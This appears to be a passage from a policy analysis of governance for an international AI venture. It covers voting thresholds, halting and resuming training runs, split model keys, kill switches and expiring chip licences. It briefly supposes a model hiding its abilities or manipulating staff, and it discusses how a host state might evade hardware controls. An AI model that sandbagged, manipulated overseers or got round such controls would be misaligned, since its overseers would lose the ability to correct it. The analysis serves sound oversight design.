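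The lower threshold applied only to the choice of satellite for the first global system, and to budgets, contracts and launches for the programme's early phases. For the other ten kinds of decision, and for later satellites, Europe could keep blocking after the 60 days. It would lose that power once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, because they could then join Canada, Australia and Japan in supplying the votes needed to reach the higher threshold.

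Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous. The members may have agreed about most things, or Europe may have conceded early because it expected to lose on day 60. The voting record can't show which explanation is right, as with hidden vetoes in the Security Council.

### The 1973 settlement

INTELSAT's founders meant these rules to be temporary. Satellite technology was changing too fast for anyone to design a permanent organisation, so they planned to renegotiate after about five years, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969). They hoped to have new rules by January 1970, but the old ones stayed in force until the members replaced them in February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

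The United States could have kept its majority in INTELSAT for longer. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) took effect only after two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the quotas, had approved it. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the other members could not have replaced the old rules without it.

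*INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), an internal American position paper, concluded that the United States' partners would never accept a permanent American veto. Doyle and Miller wanted something in return for giving it up, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain the manager for a set number of years. Rather than cut the American vote, they preferred a rule that one, two or three members could not block a decision, because a smaller vote would make it harder for the United States to get its own proposals passed. They thought a rule that two members alone could not block a decision would do the United States little harm, since it could almost always find two allies.

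The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped any governor's votes at 40 percent and divided the excess equally among the other governors on the board of about twenty. Under one rule, four governors with two thirds of the votes could approve a decision on substance. Under another, all but three governors could approve it, whatever their votes. With 40 percent, the United States could block approval under the first rule by itself, but it needed three other governors to block approval under the second.

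In 1968, European governments demanded that no group of two or three large members be able to block or impose a decision, and they got this. COMSAT kept a role in managing the system until 1979, which looks like what the Americans wanted in return, but that doesn't prove the two sides made such a trade.

An AI venture could copy the second route. If the United States held a blocking share of the votes, seven of the nine founders might still be able to pass a decision together. The United States would keep its veto in ordinary disagreements and lose it only when nearly everyone else opposed its position.

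A dominant founder may be harder to persuade to accept this later than the United States was in Intelsat. Forethought points out that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and that the United States cared most about a few early choices. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to promise a renegotiation. But today's allies can ask for better terms at the start than Europe could in 1964, because they make chips and chipmaking machines that the United States needs. Europe had no way to build a rival satellite system at the time.

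### Deadlock clauses in company contracts

Companies that own a joint venture, often with half the shares each, can also reach a deadlock. Their contracts usually start with a list of reserved matters, which are decisions that need every owner's consent, such as the budget or the sale of a major asset. Managers decide the rest. Intelsat's list of fourteen decisions served the same purpose, so such a list can work between states.

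If the owners disagree about a reserved matter, the contract may refer it to their chief executives, who have a few weeks to settle it. A dispute between states would similarly go from officials to ministers and then to heads of government. Leaders can settle a dispute over costs by trading concessions on other subjects, but in a safety dispute they might trade away a sound objection.

The next step is often mediation, in which an outsider helps the owners negotiate but can't impose an answer. States use mediators too. Trying mediation does little harm while a training run is halted, but if the run is still going, it gives more time to the side that wants to continue.

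In expert determination, the owners put a narrow question to a specialist, such as an accountant who values their shares, and promise in advance to accept the answer. A venture could ask an expert whether a training run had exceeded its approved computing power, or whether engineers had carried out a required test properly. But governments are unlikely to let an outsider decide how much risk to accept.

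Setting up a body to settle disputes can take more than a year. In August 1964, Intelsat's founders promised to create a tribunal for legal disputes and gave themselves three months to write its rules. They opened the arbitration agreement for signature the following June, and it was still not in force when the UK Foreign Office printed the treaty in 1966. A venture should therefore name its experts and their procedure before the first training run begins.

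Many contracts provide for a buy-out as a last resort. In one version, called Russian roulette, one owner names a price for half the company, and the other must either sell its half at that price or buy the first owner's half for the same amount. The first owner has a reason to name a fair price because it doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling. But suppose each half is worth €500 million and the second owner can raise only €200 million. The first can offer €300 million, knowing that the second will have to sell.

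This problem would be much worse between states, since few members could afford to buy out the United States. The buyer would also get sole control of the model, which the venture exists to prevent. Courts can end a deadlock in a company. In 2015, a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation business, because its feuding founders could no longer run it together. But no court has that power over sovereign states unless they grant it.

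Intelsat had two milder substitutes. A member could leave on three months' notice after paying its debts and a share of future costs from existing contracts. If it and the other members could not agree on the amount within three months, Intelsat's governing committee set it. Members could also refuse to pay for spending above the original estimate of $200 million. The others could then cover the shortfall and take over a corresponding part of that member's votes.

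The second substitute would suit an AI venture's budget disputes. A government that thought a new data centre was a waste of money could decline to pay and accept a smaller vote, without stopping the others from building it. But it would work poorly for safety objections, because the government would still face the danger from the larger model and would have fewer votes to oppose it. A member that left the venture also could not easily give back what its engineers had learned.

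### Stopping and resuming

Separate votes on stopping and resuming make it clear what happens when neither side reaches its threshold, provided the two thresholds fit together.

The number of votes needed to stop a training run and the number needed to resume it should generally add up to one more than the number of voters. Suppose there are nine voters and resuming takes six votes. If stopping takes five, a split of four against the run and five for it leaves the run in whatever state it was in when the dispute began, because neither side has enough votes to change it. If stopping takes only three, three members can halt a run, the other six can restart it, and the three can halt it again. Requiring four votes to stop avoids both problems.

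Nine governments can't vote quickly enough in an emergency, so someone has to be able to act first. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of staff stop a run by going to a single point of contact, a senior colleague who carries out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this job and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. In her example timetable, the person who raised the alarm explains it in writing to the compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board then decides whether to extend the pause or resume, and resuming requires a safety case.

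Hastings-Woodhouse takes her precedents from factories and building sites. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and many employers let workers halt a job that looks dangerous. American courts have protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. She notes that this legal protection covers only a person's own work, so an AI project would have to grant the power to stop other people's work itself.

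Letting anyone order a halt risks sabotage, or just too many false alarms. Suppose a venture has 500 technical staff and each raises one false alarm every five years, which makes 100 a year. If each halt lasts an hour, the venture loses about 1 percent of the year. If each lasts three days, it loses 300 days. This supports letting anyone order a short halt but requiring senior approval for a long one. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause. This would prevent more disruption but might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

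Her design relies on a single point of contact. She would also let the American president order an immediate halt, but because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks for security, that order would go through the same person. If this person were ill, bribed or asleep, neither the technician nor the president could stop the run. A venture should have at least two people on duty, from different countries, either of whom can act alone.

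The venture has no president. If each of the nine governments could order one three-day halt per training run, together they could delay a run by at most 27 days, which is tolerable in exchange for a quick way to react to a warning from intelligence services. A host government might still keep the machines running despite a halt order, unless the chips stopped working when an approval expired.

### Timetable of a disputed run

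Suppose a venture adopts this protocol with a five-member safety board, and four members must agree to resume a halted training run. Once the board has kept a run halted for more than a day, six of the nine states must also agree before it can resume.

| Time | What happens | Who can restart the run |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | A technician suspects that the model is hiding some of its abilities, and the duty officer halts the run | Nobody for an hour |
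| Monday, 10:00 | The monitoring team receives the technician's written reasons | The monitoring team, if it finds an obvious mistake |
| Monday, 15:00 | The team finds the alarm credible and informs the board and the governments | Four board members |
| Tuesday | Three board members vote to resume and two refuse | Four board members and six states |
| Day 14 | The engineers present a safety case | Four board members and six states |
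| Day 15 | The board approves it by four to one, but the states split five to four | One more state, joining the five |

The run stays halted, as it should after a credible alarm. But five governments and most of the experts now want to resume, and the chips are idle. The members might adopt Intelsat's solution and allow five votes to restart the run after another 60 days.

### Who gains by waiting

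A threshold makes the default harder to change, so lowering it over time helps whoever wants to change the default. In this dispute, the five governments that want to resume can get everything they want by waiting 60 days.

Suppose the delay costs the five a total of €5 million a day. One of the four objectors would change its vote if the engineers added new monitoring, which would cost €200 million. On the day of the failed vote, waiting for the lower threshold would cost the five €300 million, so adding the monitoring is cheaper.

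| Days since the failed vote | Cost of waiting until five votes are enough | Do the five pay €200 million for monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €300 million | Yes |
| 10 | €250 million | Yes |
| 30 | €150 million | No |
| 50 | €50 million | No |

After day 20, the five do better by waiting, and the run eventually resumes without the monitoring. If the monitoring cost €400 million, they would never pay for it. Without the lower threshold, they might pay, because they could expect the deadlock to last more than 80 days. The clause therefore weakens the objectors from the first day, before the threshold falls.

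The best argument for such a clause is that it limits what a holdout can demand. If the sixth vote belonged to a holdout that wanted €400 million for an unrelated project, the same arithmetic would limit its demand to €300 million on the first day and to less each day after that. The drawback is that the clause treats an honest objector the same way.

The lower threshold also applies in the cases where the evidence is weakest. In the earlier example, with nine members who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, a six-to-three vote to resume means the odds are 729 to 1 that resuming is safe. At five to four, the odds are only 9 to 1, and waiting sixty days does not change them, so one in ten of the runs restarted on such a vote would be dangerous. These figures ignore the board's opinion, which would improve the odds if the board had evidence of its own.

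New evidence would be a better reason to lower the threshold than the passage of time. The threshold could fall to five votes only if outside evaluators repeated the suspicious test and found nothing wrong. If the evaluators, like the governments, were right nine times out of ten, and their errors were independent of the governments', the odds that the five governments were right would rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. This rule would give the five a reason to pay for tests instead of waiting. To prevent them from picking a lenient evaluator, the four objectors should choose one from a list that all nine governments had approved in advance.

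A deadline could instead end the run for good if the members have not agreed to resume it by day 75. That would free the chips for other work, but the four objectors would gain by waiting. Any deadline lets one side gain by waiting, so drafters should give that advantage to the side whose mistake the members could more easily correct.

| Decision | A suitable rule if the members can't agree |
|---|---|
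| Annual budget | Last year's spending continues month by month |
| Ordinary contracts and chip purchases | Five votes are enough after 60 days |
| Replacing a model that has a security hole | Five votes are enough after two days, if the board consents |
| Making an emergency limit permanent | The limit stays until six members vote to lift it |
| Resuming a halted run | Six votes, or five after a clean independent test |
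| Publishing a model's weights | Six votes, however long it takes |

The budget rule has a precedent in the EU, which can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month if it starts a year without a new one. The rule covers salaries and basic operating costs, which removes most of a holdout's leverage, but it doesn't fund a larger training run.

Members can also exploit the rule for when the waiting period starts. Intelsat's 60 days ran from the day a member proposed a decision, so a member could make its proposal two months before it needed an answer and have to meet only the lower threshold by then. An AI venture could start the period when the engineers hand over complete test results, and restart it if they change the model or ask for more computing power.

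## Kill switches, chip licences and split model weights

A vote to halt a training run has no effect if the host government orders the data centre's staff to keep going. Forethought proposes putting half of the venture's computing power in the United States, but worries that the US government might take full control of the data centres once the venture has built AGI. Its proposal therefore includes kill switches and model weights that no founder can unlock alone. Other researchers have designed chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission.

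### Splitting the key to a model

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, a long secret number. The venture could split the key among the founders using Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979 and Forethought suggests in a footnote. Any k of the n holders can combine their shares to recover the key, and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the split picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, like a clock with 11 hours, so 11 counts as 0 and 12 as 1. The holders receive the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, or 10, 2 and 5 after wrapping. If the first two holders combine their values, they can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps to 3. The secret is the value of y at x = 0,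 so they subtract the slope from the first value and get 10 − 3 = 7. The first holder alone knows only that y is 10 at x = 1. Each slope from 0 to 10 would give a different secret, so all 11 possible secrets remain equally likely.

A higher threshold needs a curve with more random coefficients. *FLSSM* (2025), a paper on secure machine learning, gives the general formula for a threshold of k holders: f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹, where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Two points fix a line, three fix a parabola, and six fix the curve for a six-of-nine split.

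If each of the nine founders holds one share of the key and unlocking the weights takes six, any four can keep them locked. That matches the founders' count in Forethought's voting rules, but the shares aren't weighted by money. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, would hold one share, the same as New Zealand, and the other eight founders could unlock a model against its wishes. If the United States insisted on a veto, the venture could split the key into 12 shares, give the United States four and require nine. The other eight founders would hold only eight shares between them, so they couldn't unlock the weights without the United States, and the United States would need five of them to join it.

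Requiring every holder's share is risky even if nobody refuses, because a share can be lost. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research annulled an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The rules required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. NDTV reported that the association said it would require only two in future. If each of nine founders had a 5 percent chance of losing its share, requiring all nine shares would make the model permanently unusable 37 percent of the time, while requiring any six would do so about 0.06 percent of the time.

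In the simplest arrangement, one trusted party generates the key and could read everything it encrypts. Founders who distrust each other would want to generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever holds all of it. Shoup (2025) published a simple method that supports this and lets holders issue new shares when the membership changes. It suits groups of up to about 13.

### After six founders unlock the weights

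Splitting the key controls who can unlock a model but not what they do with it afterwards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that chips normally need decrypted weights to run a model. Anyone who obtains a decrypted copy can use it without the other founders' shares of the key, so the founders can't withdraw their consent for that copy. Splitting the key also gives the founders little control during training, when the weights are already in use on the host's machines.

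To keep control, the founders would need hardware that runs a model without letting the weights out. Many current chips offer confidential computing, which isolates data from the rest of the machine while the chip processes it. Gekker and colleagues say it was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They want a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside, but expect a complete one to be "several years away from production readiness".

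Another method never puts the weights together. In *SecureRouter* (2026), two parties each hold one of two random-looking numbers that add up to the real value, and they compute the model's answer jointly. The paper makes the standard assumption in this field that both parties follow the agreed procedure, but the founders need protection from a host that has stopped following it.

### Nine kill switches

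Under Forethought's proposal, the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the data centres' kill switches. The proposal does not specify whether each leader could use one alone. If so, every founder would have a veto over continuing a run, regardless of the treaty's two-thirds threshold. New Zealand, for example, could stop a run that the United States had started with only its own votes.

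The strength of that veto depends on who may turn the machines back on. If a simple majority of the votes is enough, the United States can restart the run immediately. If all nine founders must agree, any one of them can end the run permanently. As a compromise, the venture could treat one founder's switch as a short halt and apply the earlier thresholds of four votes to stop a run and six to resume it.

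A founder could also use its switch as a bargaining tool. If it wanted more computing time, it would only need to tell the others that it was considering a shutdown. Accidents, break-ins or sabotage could also set off a switch. If each switch had a 1 percent chance of this a year, the venture would have about a 9 percent chance of an unwanted shutdown each year.

That is a reason to make the switches reversible, so that they cut the power without damaging the chips. But a host that has taken over the building can turn the power back on. A switch that destroys the chips would work better against a takeover, but a single mistake could cost billions. The venture could let any founder cut the power but require four to agree before destroying the chips. If it required six, the United States and three allies could block the destruction.

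Forethought concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". It mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. If the United States owned half and the other eight founders a sixteenth each, one of the eight could reduce the venture's computing power by about 6 percent, and all eight together could halve it. They could punish a violation but not stop the run. This version is also safer, because a founder would probably not destroy its own property over a minor quarrel.

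Every kill switch depends on its stop signal reaching the machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block the signal. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires, because the chips stop if no renewal arrives.

### Permissions that expire

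In Petrie and colleagues' design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors the data going in and out and can stop the chip from working. This processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing power used for one training run. It could also require a licence, a digitally signed permission with an end date, for particular actions or for any use. Each licence might need signatures from all of a group of governments or from a majority of them.

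*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the part of the chip that the circuit controls stops.

Both designs leave open who should give permission. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign every change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, for example, three months, which forces chip owners to install the latest set. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

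| What nine approvers do before the rules expire | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|
| All nine sign new rules | They follow the new rules |
| At least five sign an extension | They follow the old rules |
| Neither | They lock, or fall back to a restrictive baseline |

One approver can therefore block new rules, but it takes five to shut down the chips by refusing an extension. Without the option to extend, any approver could threaten a shutdown at every deadline. If one signature were enough to extend the existing rules, a state could agree to stricter limits in public and secretly keep its own chips on the old ones. Requiring a majority makes both tactics harder, though it works less well in a very small group. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

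The baseline is a short list of permanently allowed uses, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The baseline might let small groups of chips run anything, and let larger groups run models that the approvers have declared safe. This would limit the harm from a political deadlock, since existing services could continue. But approvers could not withdraw a model from the list if they later found it dangerous, and they would struggle to correct any other mistake in the list. Aarne and Petrie expect that early versions of the technology may have to work without a baseline.

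### Who sets the limits

According to Aarne and Petrie, the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines how much risk the system allows, because every approver must sign a new restriction. Adding approvers protects better against abuse but makes the rules slower to change and probably more permissive. These are restriction vetoes, so the result is the same as in the earlier example of three members who would accept risks of 1, 3 and 10 percent.

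However, this conclusion depends on the initial rules. Loosening them also requires every signature, so the most cautious approver can block it. If the initial rules limit the risk to 3 percent, the member that prefers 1 percent can't tighten the limit and the member that prefers 10 percent can't relax it. The initial rules will last until everyone wants to change them in the same direction, so cautious founders should bargain hardest over them.

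The alternative is to let k of n votes change the rules, with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise the other states could write rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. But they also see an advantage in letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because that could stop the state from becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled, but in Forethought's venture the United States could be fairly sure that it would be the one.

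Aarne and Petrie also make a case for the veto. They suggest dropping the extension, so that any approver can stop the chips by withholding its signature. AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major party, which they think is arguably fair when the consequences could be global and even threaten human survival. The veto would do less damage if it covered only the chips used to develop new models, while those serving existing models fell back to the baseline.

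Without the extension, each approver has a permission veto, and the most cautious one sets the limit. The drawback is that every approver gets a new chance to hold out every three months. If each of nine approvers had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing at each renewal, for good reasons or bad, the chips would run for a year without a stoppage only 16 percent of the time. If five signatures were enough to extend the rules, the chance of a stoppage would be about 1 in 7,500 a year.

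Letting any one approver veto a decision is easier to defend when only two or three approvers are involved, each could build dangerous models, and each would refuse to join without a veto. With nine founders, the earlier rule requiring six votes to renew a training approval would be more practical.

### What the venture could use in 2026

Key splitting works today, although Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that researchers defined the security of methods of this kind in varying ways. NIST, the American standards agency, was still preparing standards for them at the time. The chip schemes are much less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and those an international treaty would need most are generally the least developed.

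| Technique | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Splitting a key among nine holders | Usable now, with standards in progress |
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now |
| Protecting weights while a model runs | Partial protection on sale, sealed modules years away |
| Off-switches and licences built into chips | Still need research and development |
| Training runs that start only after several governments sign | Speculative, with no prototype |

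Ansari lists basic unsettled questions about the last technique, including how to choose the signatories and what happens if one doesn't respond. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chips, and that the new chips would then take about four more years to spread widely. If work started in January 2027, the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

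A venture could move faster because it would only have to equip its own data centres, but it would still need to replace the chips it started with. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), chips without such features will probably remain in use for a substantial transition period. Petrie notes that changing the built-in software of existing security hardware would be quicker, but the result might not withstand a sophisticated physical attack.

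The founders would also have to decide who holds the signing keys. According to Gekker and colleagues, the hardware vendor holds them by default in today's confidential computing systems. If the vendor were an American company such as Nvidia, the US government might gain more influence over the locks than the treaty gave it. Keys can also be lost or destroyed, which would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to act together to use the keys.

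### If the host seizes the site

If the United States took over the venture's American data centres, sent the foreign staff home and kept the machines running, it would have half the venture's computing power and whatever models its own staff could unlock. Kill switches, chip licences and split model weights would each limit its use of these in a different way.

| Safeguard | What the host could not use | What it would still have |
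|---|---|---|
| Six-of-nine key | Models stored in encrypted form | Any model running or in training there |
| Kill switches | Machines that the others stopped for good in time | Everything, if the others hesitated |
| Expiring licences | The chips, after the licences ran out | The chips until then |

The split key would also determine whether the other eight founders could carry on without the United States. Under the six-of-nine rule, with one share each, they could unlock a backup of the model and run it in their half of the data centres. But if the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sided with the United States, neither group would have the six shares needed to unlock it. Under the 12-share version, which gives the United States a veto, the other eight could not unlock the backup even if they all agreed.

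For the chips, the length of each licence matters most. With a three-month licence, the host could get up to 90 days of computing from seized chips, while a weekly licence would limit it to seven. Petrie suggests a few days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection. The venture could therefore renew its rules every three months but its licences for large training runs every week. Petrie and colleagues also propose that the enclosure erase its secrets, and optionally disable the chip, if anyone tampers with it.

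Whether a host would try this depends on what it expects to gain. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two rival blocs can keep to an agreement or break it and race. The agreement could hold if a race has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the first to defect has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, and winning is worth only about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

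Under these conditions, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, only slightly more than the 1 from keeping the agreement. The agreement then holds only if the blocs consider a catastrophe worse than losing. A host that already has the data centres might put its chance of winning at 90 percent, which raises the value of defecting to 1.2. Locked chips and split keys would make a seizure less tempting by lowering the host's chance of winning.

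But locks could also help a defector. If one state found a way to free its own chips from the rules, it could veto every change and leave the other states' chips restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility might be enough to make binding rules unacceptable to major states. They think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported how their owners use them, because the other states could then respond to a violation by immediately dropping their own limits. That would prevent one state from getting far ahead, but it would also restart the race.

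Even if no one broke the lock, a chip-producing state could eventually make chips without it. This would take time and probably foreign suppliers, because no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The founders in that supply chain could respond to a seizure by cutting off deliveries.

Many governments may refuse chips that foreigners can switch off. For this reason, Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, and he notes that nobody has designed a detailed system for sharing the power to switch chips off among several countries. He argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors use. Seals, cameras and resident inspectors from several countries could provide some of that evidence now. They would make it hard for the host to seize the site secretly, though they could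 not prevent a seizure.

Until locked chips exist, where the venture puts its data centres may matter more than any of these devices. Spreading them out leaves the other founders with working machines after a seizure, but it also creates more places to steal the weights from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights at a few sites, and warns that securing them against the most capable states could take many years. Two large sites in different countries, each able to run the venture's best model, would be a reasonable compromise. But if only the American site could train the next model, the other founders would still depend on the United States to obey a vote to stop.

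## Optional programmes on the European Space Agency model

A member that objects only to the cost of a project needs the right to stay out and let the others pay, not the power to stop it. The European Space Agency (ESA), which has 23 member states, has worked this way for half a century. Its members disagree about rockets, astronauts and Mars, and they settle most of these disagreements by funding different programmes.

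### What every member pays for

Article V of ESA's Convention, its founding treaty, divides the agency's work into mandatory and optional activities. All members take part in the mandatory activities, which include education, studies of future projects, technological research and a scientific programme with its own satellites, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1981). Rockets, human spaceflight, Earth observation, navigation and telecommunications are mostly optional. All members take part in an optional programme "apart from those that formally declare themselves not interested".

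Each member can still veto the funding for mandatory activities. Members contribute in proportion to national income and must agree unanimously on the total for the next five years, much as EU governments must for their long-term budget. One reluctant member can therefore hold down the science budget. In 2019 that budget got its first significant increase in 25 years.

### How an optional programme starts

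The Convention and its third annex set out the procedure:

1. The chair of ESA's Council, on which every member has a seat, sends the proposal to all members.
2. The Council decides whether ESA may run the programme. This takes a majority of all members, with one vote each, so 12 of the 23.
3. Members that don't want to join have three months to declare themselves out.
4. The participants write a Declaration, which covers the phases, the timetable, the expected cost, each state's share and the first sum that they are bound to pay. A state that can't accept the terms by the deadline drops out.

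Once a state has opted out of a programme, it has no vote on matters that concern only that programme. Participants have one vote each, however much they pay, and two thirds of them must approve the programme's annual budget. To start a new phase, two thirds of them must be in favour, and those in favour must also provide two thirds of the money.

A participant that pays more than a third of the cost can veto the next phase. But the others can arrange to continue at their own expense, which makes this veto weaker than most of those described so far. Participants may leave if the cost rises more than 20 percent above the original estimate for reasons other than inflation.

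In 1987 the British government refused to pay for Ariane 5, a large new rocket. If the project had required unanimous approval, Britain could have stopped it or demanded concessions in return for its consent. Instead, the other members built Ariane 5 without British money, and it flew 117 times.

### Work for the countries that pay

Governments find it easier to fund a programme when the money comes back to their own companies. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, a country's share of the value of contracts divided by its share of contributions. If a country pays 10 percent of the contributions and its companies win 8 percent of the contract value, its coefficient is 0.8. The Convention's annex on industrial policy sets a target of 1, gives more weight to contracts for advanced technology, and originally set a floor of 0.8. ESA must take special measures for a country below the floor.

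This rule also discourages governments from staying out of a programme in the hope of a better offer, because they would lose the contracts as well as the vote. But it sometimes forces ESA to choose a supplier for its nationality, even if another would be cheaper or better.

An AI venture could return chip orders, research jobs and computing time to its contributors. A member that paid 10 percent of the cost of an optional programme might get 10 percent of the hours on its machines. But the venture should not share out safety testing this way, because the best evaluators may all work in two or three countries. Nor should every contributor store a copy of the weights. Sharing out the work could also distort votes on safety. If companies in six countries expect contracts from the next, larger training run, they will lobby their governments before the vote on whether it is safe.

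### The 2025 ministerial council

ESA's members set its budget at meetings of ministers about every three years. In Bremen in November 2025, the agency asked for €22.25 billion and the ministers funded almost exactly that. The total was first reported as €22.1 billion, and ESA (2025) later revised it to €22.3 billion. Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025) reports that ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said the agency typically gets 90 to 93 percent of what it requests. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) reports that the budget was 32 percent larger than in 2022, or 17 percent after inflation.

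Germany promised about €5.1 billion in ESA's 2025 prices, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). That is 23 percent of the total and more than any other member promised. Each promise is tied to a particular programme, and ESA (2025) notes in its subscription tables that the programme's Declaration governs the commitment.

The healthy total hid some large differences. The budget for human and robotic exploration and the British contribution shrank the most, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025). The totals don't show whether one caused the other, but they do show that ministers can turn down part of a programme without voting against it. They subscribe less, and the agency has to scale the programme back or slow it down.

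### An asteroid mission that missed its asteroid

Some projects can't be made smaller to fit the money available. ESA and NASA planned a joint test of whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course. NASA's craft would crash into the asteroid while a European one, the Asteroid Impact Mission, observed from nearby. In December 2016, ESA asked its members for about €250 million to build the European craft. Germany, whose money the mission needed, gave priority to a Mars mission instead. Other countries had offered to pay, but their contributions weren't enough to build a working spacecraft, so ESA had to drop the mission.

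NASA still hit the asteroid in September 2022, with only a small Italian satellite there to photograph the impact. By then, ESA's engineers had redesigned their mission as a cheaper one called Hera. Ministers funded it in November 2019, this time with Germany as the largest contributor, and in 2020 ESA signed a €129 million contract with the Bremen company OHB. Hera launched in October 2024, two years after the impact that the mission was originally meant to observe.

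Germany had no veto over the asteroid mission, but its refusal to pay had the same effect. When countries can opt out of a project, none of them has a formal veto, but any country whose money the project needs can still block it by withholding that money.

A large contributor can do even more damage by changing its mind partway through a programme. In 1987, ESA's members took on Hermes, a small spaceplane that France had proposed. Germany, the second-largest contributor, pressed for savings as it faced the cost of reunification, and in 1992 ministers gave up on building the plane.

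### A medical model that one member won't pay for

Suppose the nine members of an AI venture are considering a model that reads medical scans, which would cost €900 million, or €100 million each. Eight members value it at €150 million each, but New Zealand, with few hospitals to use it in, values it at only €60 million. Under unanimity, New Zealand would block the model or ask for at least €40 million to cover its loss. If it can opt out, it loses nothing, and the other eight pay €112.5 million each, which is still less than the model is worth to them. If New Zealand changes its mind, it can pay a fee to use the finished service.

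The arrangement can survive a few more departures, until six participants are left paying €150 million each and just breaking even. If another left, the remaining five would have to pay €180 million each and would give up. If the United States had agreed to pay 52 percent, its departure alone would raise the average bill for the other eight from €54 million to €112.5 million. The asteroid mission had the same problem, although here the eight could still afford the higher bill.

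Opting out works less well if the venture can't keep non-payers from using the result. If it plans to publish the scan reader free of charge, every member does best by staying out and letting the others pay, and the model may never be built even though all nine want it. Europe's weather satellite organisation, EUMETSAT, has kept contributions to its main satellites mandatory, although getting every member to agree on the cost is slow. An AI venture might also require contributions to work that benefits everyone, such as safety research and the security of its data centres.

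### A release that harms members who stayed out

Now suppose that five of the nine members have trained a general model as an optional programme and want to publish its weights. Each of the five expects €200 million in benefits. There is a 2 percent chance that criminals will use the model for attacks that cost each of the nine countries €8 billion, so the expected loss is €160 million per country. (All these figures are invented, and the real ones would be much less certain.)

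| | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five participants | €200 million | €160 million | €40 million gain |
| Each of the four others | nothing | €160 million | €160 million loss |
| All nine together | €1 billion | €1.44 billion | €440 million loss |

Under ESA's voting rule, only the five participants vote, and all five vote yes. The four members that stayed out saved their share of the training cost, but a cyberattack could still affect them. ESA's earlier vote on whether to accept the programme would not have protected them either, because the five participants are a majority of the nine members.

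A vote of all nine with a threshold of six would block the release, with five in favour and four against, but the five could buy the sixth vote. They gain €200 million between them, so they could offer one of the four, say, €180 million. It would accept because the payment exceeds its expected loss, and the other three would be left with expected losses of €480 million. This is another reason to require the consent of a safety board as well, since the board has no losses to be compensated for.

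Opting out also leaves the vote to members that think a training run is safe, since those that consider it reckless are the most likely to stay out. If three members can afford a run and nobody else has a say, the effective threshold is three votes out of nine. At the earlier error rate of 10 percent, at least three of the nine will mistake a harmful project for a good one in 5.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.006 percent for at least six. An optional programme can therefore bring back most of the unilateralist's curse, even if all the venture's other votes need a supermajority.

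### Compensation instead of a vote

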